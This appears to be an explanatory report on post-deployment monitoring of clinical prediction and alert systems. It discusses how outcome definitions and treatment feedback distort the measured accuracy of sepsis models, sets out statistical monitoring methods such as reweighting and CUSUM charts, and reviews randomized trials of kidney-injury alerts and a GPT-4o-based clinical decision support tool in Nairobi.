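Some outcomes never appear in the hospital's own records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 97 of the University of Michigan's patients with sepsis died in the hospital, but 133 died within 30 days. An analysis limited to hospital deaths would have missed at least 36 of the deaths within 30 days.

Emergency departments have a similar problem because most patients go home. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. In 68%, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted to the same hospital. If a flagged patient goes home and another hospital treats the sepsis, the first hospital will count the flag as a false alarm.

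Death registries, insurance claims and data exchanges between hospitals can fill some of these gaps. If a hospital cannot follow a patient, it should record the outcome as unknown. Otherwise, the patient will appear to have stayed well.

### How the definition of sepsis changed the verdict on Epic's model

Even with complete data, the result depends on how the hospital defines the outcome. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the university's 2021 external validation of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63 in nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. The model sent alerts for almost one in five patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case.

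Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but the two groups defined the start of sepsis differently. Under Epic's definition, a model gets credit for detecting sepsis when clinicians do, but an alert is most valuable before then.

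Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of timing directly. For 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, they used each patient's highest score before one of three cutoffs. The signs of treatment in the last row are orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests.

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
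|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The same model appears to perform well in the first row but no better than chance in the last. The first row doesn't show that the model gives early warning, because it includes scores calculated after the patient already had sepsis. Even the second row overstates how well the model warns doctors early, because in 84.8% of sepsis cases they had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

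However, the last row may understate the model's performance. A lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47% of sepsis cases, and doctors also order this test for other reasons. An earlier cutoff also gives the model less data, so its reliance on doctors' actions does not explain the whole drop.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of this first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest came from Kamran and colleagues. The highest came from a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, though differences between the hospitals' patients may also have contributed to the gap.

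Dutta and colleagues tested the second version against three definitions of sepsis on the same patients. The first, Sepsis-3, is common in research, and Mass General Brigham had used it to train its model. The second is based on SEP-1, the US quality measure. The CDC designed the third, the Adult Sepsis Event, for surveillance. The model ran in silent mode, so its alerts could not prompt the cultures and antibiotics that help define a case. The table gives results at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition.

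| Definition | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could quote the AUROC under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis and the positive predictive value under Sepsis-3, and both numbers would be correct. Hospitals should therefore choose a definition before they see the results, and also report results under at least one other definition.

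The second version also seems to give more warning than the first before clinicians act. Dutta and colleagues reported that its AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate order, even though they concluded that it lost no significant accuracy when they included only scores from before treatment. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop across four health systems, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when they excluded scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

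### Grades of linkage strength

Noori and colleagues list several ways to link an outcome to an AI output, including closeness in time, automated queries and statements from clinicians. They suggest recording the strength of each link but do not define a scale. A hospital could use one like this:

| Grade | Evidence | What could still explain the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close in time | The action came within the attribution window | Nobody had seen the alert |
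| 2. Seen by the team | Someone caring for the patient had the alert on screen before the action | The person who acted never heard about it |
| 3. Seen by the person who acted | That person had the alert or score on screen first | The person had already decided to act |
| 4. Order placed inside the alert | The order carries the alert's identifier | The alert was a convenient place for an order already planned |
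| 5. Clinician's attestation | The clinician says that the alert prompted the action | The clinician misremembers, or gives the expected answer |

In the antibiotics example, the link between the score and the order is grade 1. It would be grade 3 if the audit log showed that at 02:15 the doctor had opened a patient list containing the score. Software can assign the first four grades to every alert, so a hospital needs to interview clinicians only about a sample of alerts and any case under investigation.

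These grades describe individual cases and cannot show how many actions the alerts caused overall, because even a doctor who sincerely credits an alert might have noticed the problem ten minutes later without it. To estimate that total, a hospital needs a comparison group of similar patients without alerts, as in Bern. Noori and colleagues also mention trial emulation, in which researchers use existing records to imitate a randomized trial. Such a comparison might show how many extra tests the alerts led to, but not which patients had those extra tests.

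How an interviewer asks for an attestation can change the answer. "What made you order antibiotics?" is a better opening than "Did the alert help?" It is best to ask during the same shift, while the clinician still remembers. Clinicians will speak more freely if managers cannot use their answers against them. Eberhard and colleagues would similarly treat any use of audit logs to assess or discipline individuals as high-risk, with separate justification and oversight.

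## Detecting a decline in accuracy when treatment changes the outcome

Even if a hospital links every trigger to the right outcome, the trigger may have changed that outcome. A sepsis alert that leads to early antibiotics can prevent the deterioration it predicted, and the records will then show a false alarm. This effect, called treatment feedback, can make a good model appear to get worse or hide a real decline. Some researchers call it performativity, or confounding medical interventions.

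### How treatment lowers the measured accuracy

Suppose a model sends alerts about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat 80 of the 100 patients without knowing who would deteriorate, and the treated group contains 32 of the 40. Treatment prevents half of those 32 deteriorations, so 24 patients still deteriorate. The hospital calculates a positive predictive value of 24%, although 40% of the patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

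| Share of alerted patients treated | Deteriorations prevented | Deteriorations observed | Measured positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| 40% | 8 | 32 | 32% |
| 80% | 16 | 24 | 24% |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20% |

Measured sensitivity falls too. If another 10 patients deteriorate without an alert, the model has identified 40 of the 50 patients at risk, or 80%. But the hospital counts only 24 of 34, or 71%, because treatment kept the other 16 from deteriorating.

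If staff gradually come to trust the alerts, the hospital moves down the table and its monitoring chart shows a steady decline, although the model has not changed. Missing a real decline is more dangerous. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 30 of every 100 alerted patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff notice the extra false alarms and treat only 40% of alerted patients. Treatment prevents 6 of the 30 deteriorations, so 24 occur and the measured value is still 24%.

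Clinicians' trust in an alert does change in practice. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite research that found clinicians' willingness to respond to a sepsis alert called TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it.

Retraining on the new data can make matters worse. A model that learns from the 24 observed deteriorations will give similar patients a risk of 24% instead of 40%, which may be too low to trigger an alert. If staff then stop treating these patients early, the rate of deterioration will rise again.

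Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Many definitions of sepsis require a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that persuades a doctor to order both can help a doubtful case meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they found for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They note that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model went live, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems had previously used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may have been distorted in the same way. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

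### What the hospital wants to know and what it can observe

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(0) without the extra treatment and Y(1) with it, and a value of 1 means the patient deteriorates. A is 1 if staff give the extra treatment and 0 if they don't. The hospital observes only Y(0) for untreated patients and only Y(1) for treated patients.

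For a model meant to predict what happens without extra treatment, the target is P(Y(0) = 1 | alert), the probability that an alerted patient would deteriorate if untreated. In the example it is 40%. The hospital can calculate only P(Y = 1 | alert), which combines two groups:

P(Y = 1 | alert) = P(A = 0 | alert) × P(Y(0) = 1 | alert, A = 0) + P(A = 1 | alert) × P(Y(1) = 1 | alert, A = 1)

= 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24

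The hospital does not know how many of the 80 treated patients would have deteriorated without treatment. Eight of the 20 untreated patients deteriorated, so the target is at least 8%. It is 88% if all 80 treated patients would also have deteriorated without treatment. If treatment never causes a deterioration, the 16 patients who deteriorated despite treatment would also have done so without it, which raises the lower limit to 24%. A larger sample would not narrow this range. To narrow it, the hospital has to make an assumption about how staff choose whom to treat, or change how they choose.

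Treatment is also hard to define. A patient with possible sepsis may get fluids, closer observation, or antibiotics an hour earlier than usual, but the treatment variable A has to be either 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues assume that the distinction between treated and untreated patients is always clear.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

The simplest remedy is to exclude treated patients from the calculation. In the example, 8 of the 20 untreated patients deteriorated, which gives the correct estimate of 40%. This works because staff chose whom to treat without regard to who would deteriorate. If they had recognized and treated 36 of the 40 patients at risk, only 4 of the 20 untreated patients would have deteriorated, and the estimate would have been 20%.

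In the 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues identify two conditions under which this method can still detect a change. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors that affect the decision to treat, would have had the same risk without treatment. This condition fails if a doctor treats a patient because they look gray and confused, but the record doesn't include those signs.

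The other condition allows such hidden reasons but requires their effect to stay constant. Suppose the untreated patients with a given score always have a risk 20 percentage points lower than all patients with that score. If the true risk across all these patients falls from 40% to 30%, the rate among the untreated falls from 20% to 10%, so the hospital underestimates the risk but still measures the 10-point drop correctly.

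Both conditions apply to measures calculated at a given score, such as calibration. Meeting them does not make the AUROC reliable, because it also depends on the mix of patients. When staff treat most high-risk patients, the untreated group is mostly low-risk, and its AUROC can change only because staff treat more people.

The team tested the method in simulations in which accuracy declined either for patients at all levels of risk or mainly for those at highest risk. When simulated doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the method detected the general decline almost as quickly. It took much longer to detect the decline among high-risk patients, the group that matters most for a sepsis alert, because few of them remained untreated.

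In another simulation, the researchers changed the doctors' hidden reasons for treating just as the model's accuracy declined. This reduced the chance of detecting the decline by 30%. They consider such a coincidence unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when accuracy fell. However, one event can change both the model's accuracy and doctors' reasons for treating. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, hospitals had different patients and treated them differently.

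Feng and colleagues illustrated this with records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020, though the chart had started to climb in May. Possible causes included a different mix of surgical patients, the effects of COVID-19 on their health and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. A change in drug use could have altered which patients remained untreated, so the alarm does not prove that the model had become less accurate. The researchers also could not test feedback from the model itself, because they applied the model to old records.

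### Reweighting by the chance of treatment

If staff treat sicker patients more often, a hospital can correct for the difference as long as the record shows who was sicker. Suppose that, of 100 alerted patients, 50 have severe symptoms and 50 have mild symptoms. Without treatment, 30 of the severe group and 10 of the mild group would deteriorate. Staff treat 90% of the severe group and 70% of the mild group. This leaves 5 untreated patients with severe symptoms, of whom 3 deteriorate, and 15 with mild symptoms, of whom 3 deteriorate. The rate among untreated patients is 6 out of 20, or 30%, which is lower than the 40% of all alerted patients who would deteriorate without treatment.

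Reweighting lets each untreated patient also represent similar patients whom staff treated. One in ten patients with severe symptoms went untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts as 10. Three in ten patients with mild symptoms went untreated, so each of those three counts as 3.33. Three untreated patients deteriorated in each group, so the estimate becomes 3 × 10 + 3 × 3.33 = 40 deteriorations among 100 patients, which is correct.

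Besides conditional exchangeability, the method needs positivity, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated. If staff treated 49 of the 50 patients in the severe group, the one untreated patient would represent all 50. The estimate would be about 60% if that patient deteriorated and 10% if not. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that this problem becomes more likely as a model gets more accurate, because staff have more reason to follow it.

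The hospital also has to estimate how likely patients are to be treated before monitoring can begin. It must run the model for a period just to learn how staff respond, then check that they still respond the same way.

### Checking a separate prediction for each treatment

A hospital can avoid both the weights and the positivity condition if its model gives two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without. After staff decide, software compares the outcome with the prediction for the option they chose. In the example with 80% of patients treated, a good model would predict a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. These predictions match the outcomes, since 8 of 20 untreated patients and 16 of 80 treated patients deteriorate. If staff later treat everyone, the rate among treated patients is still 20%, so the change in staff behavior does not cause a false alarm.

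The method still requires conditional exchangeability, because a hidden change in which patients get treatment can look like a change in accuracy. It can also raise an alarm about a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated, so staff need to know how the model performed at the start. The main practical obstacle is that COMPOSER and Epic's sepsis model each produce only one score.

### Randomizing treatment or alerts

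The 2023 study considers randomizing the treatment itself, with known probabilities that can favor the option the model recommends. The hospital then knows the correct weights and doesn't have to guess why staff treated one patient and not another, because hidden reasons cannot affect the choice.

Withholding a random share of alerts interferes less, since doctors can still treat as they see fit. It estimates the risk under usual care, which is arguably more useful to a hospital than the risk with no treatment. Suppose staff would treat 30% of the patients even without an alert. Of every 100 patients whose alert the hospital withholds, treatment prevents 6 deteriorations and 34 occur, so the estimate is 34%. With 100 such patients the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so a hospital would need many more to detect a small decline. Withholding alerts may also harm patients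 if the alerts work. Still, the checklist in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* calls for evaluators either to show that the model did not influence care or to keep a comparison group without displayed signals.

### How the methods compared in simulation

A 2023 study by Feng and colleagues compares these approaches for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. In the simulation, doctors could discharge a patient with or without a follow-up appointment within five days. The researchers made the model less accurate after the 500th patient, using 12 scenarios that varied which treatment and which patients the change affected and how large it was. They tested each method on ordinary data, in which doctors closely followed the model, and on data with randomized treatment.

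The naive method, which ignores treatment feedback, gave erratic results. It detected the decline fastest when accuracy fell for all patients, but partly because the measured positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live, before accuracy fell. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Checking the prediction for the chosen treatment was consistently the most powerful of the methods that accounted for feedback. Its advantage was usually largest when the decline was small or affected few patients. The method performed about as well on ordinary data as on randomized data. Randomization helped reweighting more, because it prevented extreme weights. But randomization sped up detection only when the decline affected patients with a follow-up appointment, which doctors otherwise arranged less often. It slowed detection when the decline affected patients without an appointment,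 because it left fewer of them to observe.

These results probably overstate how well the methods that use ordinary data work. The simulated doctors based their decisions only on the model's predictions, which guaranteed conditional exchangeability, and the researchers ignored errors in estimating the chances of treatment. Doctors in real hospitals also act on what they see at the bedside. The researchers recommend that teams simulate violations of the assumptions before choosing a method.

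They also list distortions that none of these methods address. Staff may run the model only for difficult patients, or too early in a hospital stay. A hospital may also be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model once rated that person high risk, in which case the prediction helps cause the readmission.

### Scores that follow clinicians' suspicions

Clinicians' actions can affect the score as well as the outcome. The AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first sign of treatment. The drop could reflect both the model's reliance on clinicians' orders and its having less data earlier in the stay. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

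To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. This suggests, roughly, that over half of the drop in Epic's model came from having earlier and less complete data, and the rest from its reliance on clinicians' orders. Results by type of order also suggest this reliance. Excluding scores after the first blood culture order, which often reflects a strong suspicion of sepsis, reduced Epic's AUROC to 0.53. Excluding scores after the first order for fluids reduced it only to 0.61.

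*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey that suggests why the usual outcome definitions hide this problem. The researchers showed 153 clinicians at three medical centers descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model's alert could therefore come six hours before the patient met that definition, but after many clinicians would have started treatment. The respondents may have been more willing to treat in a survey than at the bedside, especially if they guessed that all the cases were sepsis.

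A model that counts doctors' orders can keep a stable AUROC while adding nothing to what doctors know. A new policy can also change its scores without any change in the patients. For example, a campaign against unnecessary antibiotics would have lowered some scores from Epic's first model, which counted antibiotic orders. A hospital should therefore track the accuracy of scores produced before the first sign of treatment, alongside the usual AUROC.

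### CUSUM charts

Once a hospital has chosen a measure, it needs a rule for deciding when a fall is more than chance. A simple control chart raises an alarm when one value is far from normal. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up smaller deviations, which makes it better at detecting a slight but lasting decline. To detect a fall, the chart uses this formula:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (m − xₜ) − k)

Here xₜ is the latest value, m is the normal value, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum starts at 0 and cannot go below it. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h.

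Suppose a hospital has 600 alerts a month and a normal positive predictive value of 40% after correction for treatment feedback. It sets k at 1 percentage point and h at 6.

| Month | Positive predictive value | Shortfall from 40% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 42% | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 38% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 37% | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 39% | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 37% | 3 | 5 |
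| 8 | 36% | 4 | 8: alarm |

With 600 alerts, chance alone gives the monthly value a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A chart that raises an alarm only when a single value falls to 34%, three standard deviations below normal, would have raised none in these eight months.

A lower limit detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The following averages are approximate and assume that only chance causes variation from month to month.

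| Alarm limit (h) | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a lasting fall of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 39 months | 4.4 months |
| 6 points | 119 months | 6.4 months |
| 8 points | 338 months | 8.3 months |

Influenza seasons, staff changes and new wards also add variation, so real charts will raise more false alarms than this. A hospital can estimate how many by running the chart on past data from a stable period.

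Hospitals often don't know the normal value exactly, particularly at a new site. The CUSUM that Feng and colleagues developed in 2022 estimates it from an initial group of patients and keeps refining the estimate. Software then simulates many sequences of outcomes in which accuracy has not changed, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, would cause an alarm. In tests, the false alarm rate exceeded 10% when the initial group was small and approached 10% as the group grew.

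Regular retraining makes a decline in accuracy harder to detect. In one simulation with a small change in patients' risks, the model often adapted before the chart had enough evidence to raise an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs ended in one. This is a good result if the retrained model is accurate, but to check that, a hospital has to keep the patients it uses for monitoring separate from those it uses for retraining.

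### Repeated tests, small groups and late outcomes

A common mistake is to apply an ordinary significance test repeatedly. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital has a 93% chance of at least one in a year, assuming the weeks are independent. Testing 20 patient groups every month at the same 5% rate would produce about 12 false alarms a year. The usual remedy is to divide a fixed allowance for false alarms among all the tests, which makes each test less sensitive.

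Detecting a decline also takes a long time in small groups. For a single test with a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital needs about 140 alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in positive predictive value from 40% to 30%, and about 580 to detect a fall to 35%. A group with 30 alerts a month would take about 5 months to produce 140 alerts and 19 months to produce 580. If staff treated 80% of the group and the hospital monitored only untreated patients, these times would increase to about two years and eight years.

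A hospital can choose a few groups in advance, based on where harm is most likely, and combine data over longer periods for the rest. In the readmission simulation, monitoring a particular group helped when the decline was confined to that group, but it helped less when the researchers had defined the group slightly wrongly.

Some outcomes also take time to confirm. A readmission is known on the day it happens, but a hospital must wait 30 days to be sure that a patient was not readmitted. If it calculates the positive predictive value before then from only the patients whose outcome is known, readmitted patients will be overrepresented and the model will look more accurate than it is. The hospital should include only patients whose 30 days have passed, which delays every alarm by at least a month. For Clalit's model, which predicts hospital care over the next year, the delay would be a year.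 Feng and colleagues' 2022 method assumes that outcomes are available immediately.

### Testing for changed inputs

Because outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, many monitoring systems track the inputs instead. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests that have known error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

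The paper, revised in 2026, distinguishes between testing whether the data have changed and testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ. The first test assumes that the distributions before and after deployment are the same unless the data show otherwise. The second requires strong evidence that M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ, where M₀ is the earlier performance and M₁ is the current performance. A hospital might set τ at 5 percentage points to limit alarms to declines large enough to matter.

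A permutation test can check for a change in the data. The analyst measures how much this month's patients differ from last year's, then pools the two groups and randomly divides the patients into groups of the original sizes. After repeating the random division perhaps 1,000 times, the analyst counts how many divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% do, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The method works with many kinds of data, but it may need a very large sample when there are many inputs.

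A hospital can run tests on inputs immediately because they don't require outcomes. It can then use its limited budget for chart review to check whether accuracy has fallen. Dolin and colleagues suggest having experts review the most informative cases, or using a substitute outcome such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Substitutes can be misleading when alerts affect treatment. For example, if a hospital uses antibiotic orders as a stand-in for sepsis, every alert that prompts an order will appear correct.

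The main objection to monitoring inputs is that a change in them need not reduce accuracy. At Clalit, the new laboratory kit clearly shifted one input but had little effect on most patients' predicted risks. Large hospitals will detect many such changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of one input in two periods. It measures the largest gap between the periods in the share of patients below any given value. With 200 patients in each period, the gap must exceed about 13.6 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each period, a gap of 0.6 points is enough, and a difference that small may not affect anyone's care.

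Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If a new treatment halves the risk of deterioration for patients with a certain set of test results, the model will overestimate their risk. Dolin and colleagues call this concept drift, and detecting it requires data on patient outcomes. A hospital that checks accuracy only after a test detects a change in the inputs would miss it. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether the distribution of correct and incorrect predictions among patients has changed, which can reveal a problem in one group while average accuracy stays the same.

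Treatment feedback can still distort the results of their performance tests. Suppose a hospital measures a positive predictive value of 40% in silent mode and 24% after the alerts go live, with a few hundred alerts in each period. A test with τ at 5 points would show a significant decline. That result would be correct for the observed outcomes, but as in the first example, successful treatment could account for the whole decline. Dolin and colleagues list feedback loops among the causes of concept drift but leave causal analysis to future work. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, also warn that clinicians' responses to predictions alter the outcomes later used to judge the model. The hospital could avoid a misleading alarm by using the same test to compare patients from the silent period with patients whose alerts it later withheld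 at random.

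## Trials that compare care with and without the trigger

A hospital that randomly withholds some of its alerts can also learn whether the alerts improve care. Because chance decides who gets an alert, the two groups should be about equally sick and have equally attentive doctors, even in ways that aren't recorded. Suppose 70% of patients in the alert group get antibiotics within three hours, compared with 62% in the control group. The alerts then account for about 8 of every 70 prompt treatments in the alert group, an estimate the hospital could not have obtained by linking alerts to orders.

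For patients in the control group, the system should still run the model, apply the same threshold and log a silent alert whenever a real one would have appeared. Otherwise the hospital cannot tell which control patients would have had an alert, or when to start measuring the delay to treatment. The log should also show each patient's assigned group, who opened the chart during a silent alert, and any real alert that reached the control group by mistake. Staff cannot respond to a silent alert, so a rule that suppresses repeats after a response never takes effect. Silent alerts may therefore outnumber real ones, so following each patient from the first alert is safer than comparing alert counts.

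### Kidney alerts in six hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often goes unnoticed. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert for it in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. The alert used a fixed rule, not AI. It fired when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week.

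Between March 2018 and December 2019, the EHR randomly assigned 6,030 patients to real or silent alerts. A real alert popped up whenever someone who could order treatment opened the chart, and offered a set of suggested tests. Silent alerts recorded who opened the charts of control patients. Real alerts reached a median of seven clinicians per patient, and silent alerts would have reached the same number.

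| Outcome within 14 days | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The alerts had no overall benefit, but in the two non-teaching hospitals 59 of 379 patients with alerts died, compared with 33 of 386 without. The relative risk of death was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 after adjustment for differences between the two groups at the start.

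This result could still be due to chance, because the researchers had planned to compare the hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. In the two years before the trial, however, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury in the non-teaching hospitals also died within 14 days, so the control group's death rate was not unusually low. Wilson and colleagues think the harm may be real but say it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

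The team used the records to test several explanations. Patients with alerts were more likely to have an order for a fluid drip (38.4% against 34.8%), and too much fluid can be dangerous. But adjusting for fluids did not explain the difference in deaths, and neither did adjusting for breathing rate, oxygen levels, drugs, kidney consultations, the seniority of those who saw the alerts or the number of other alerts. If the increase in fluid orders was similar in the non-teaching hospitals, it was also too small to explain a 7-point difference. However, this kind of analysis loses some of the protection of randomization, because clinicians chose which patients got fluids.

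The records could not show what the clinicians were thinking. Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts may have distracted them from more important problems, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Teaching hospitals may also have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that caught the resulting mistakes. Reviewing the charts of the 92 patients who died and interviewing their clinicians might have helped. But the investigators did not know which group each patient was in until enrollment ended, and by then many clinicians would have forgotten the details.

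Eleven of the patients never had kidney injury. The alert fired because laboratory errors had raised their creatinine results, so a reviewer would need the original values, not the corrected ones, to trace the cause.

Findings on kidney alerts also vary with study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a later trial, notes that seven of ten earlier nonrandomized studies found better patient outcomes, whereas three randomized trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. The meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* concludes that the alerts probably do not reduce deaths by as much as 10%, and links them to more dialysis. Alerts that give more specific advice may work better. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) describes a trial with over 5,000 patients taking drugs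 that could worsen their kidney injury. Alerts led clinicians to stop more of these drugs, and one subgroup had better outcomes.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a language-model trigger at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Whenever a clinician types in a key field of the EHR, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and then moves out of it, a tool called AI Consult sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

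In early tests, the EHR treated closing a red pop-up as leaving the field where the clinician was typing, so it ran the model on an unfinished note, which could produce another red pop-up. Engineers fixed this before the launch. Without a record of what had started each run, the repeated alerts could have looked like model errors.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it in silent mode for the rest. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

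The ratings have weaknesses. The published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, both very high rates. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the high baseline and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a visit contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

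Penda tracked ignored alerts by calculating the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last response in at least one category was red. If the clinician fixed the problem, the model ran again and usually returned yellow or green. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, which suggested that the alerts were having little effect. Penda then made the tool faster, trained staff and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

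A visit left in red does not always contain a mistake, as the physicians' ratings show.

| Last response in the category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Raters found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, but they found errors in a third of the treatment plans left in green. The measure is also easy to game, because a clinician can sometimes turn a red response green by rewording the note without changing the care. Clinicians could also rate responses with a thumbs up or down, but did so for only 12.5% of them.

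The silent responses showed that clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some of the problems that caused red alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed in the control group. The reduction in diagnostic errors was larger in visits with red alerts, at about 31%, but comparing only those visits is risky because, after this learning, the two groups of visits may no longer have been alike.

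Two patients died in cases that Penda's safety team reviewed. In the control group, a young adult had chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the model logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and red alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw these alerts, because the case occurred early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the system did not yet record acknowledgments.

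*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

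After adjustment for the clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 of 675 patients were in the AI group, compared with 1,088 of 1,489 at Zimmerman. The trial had enough patients to reliably detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a small benefit.

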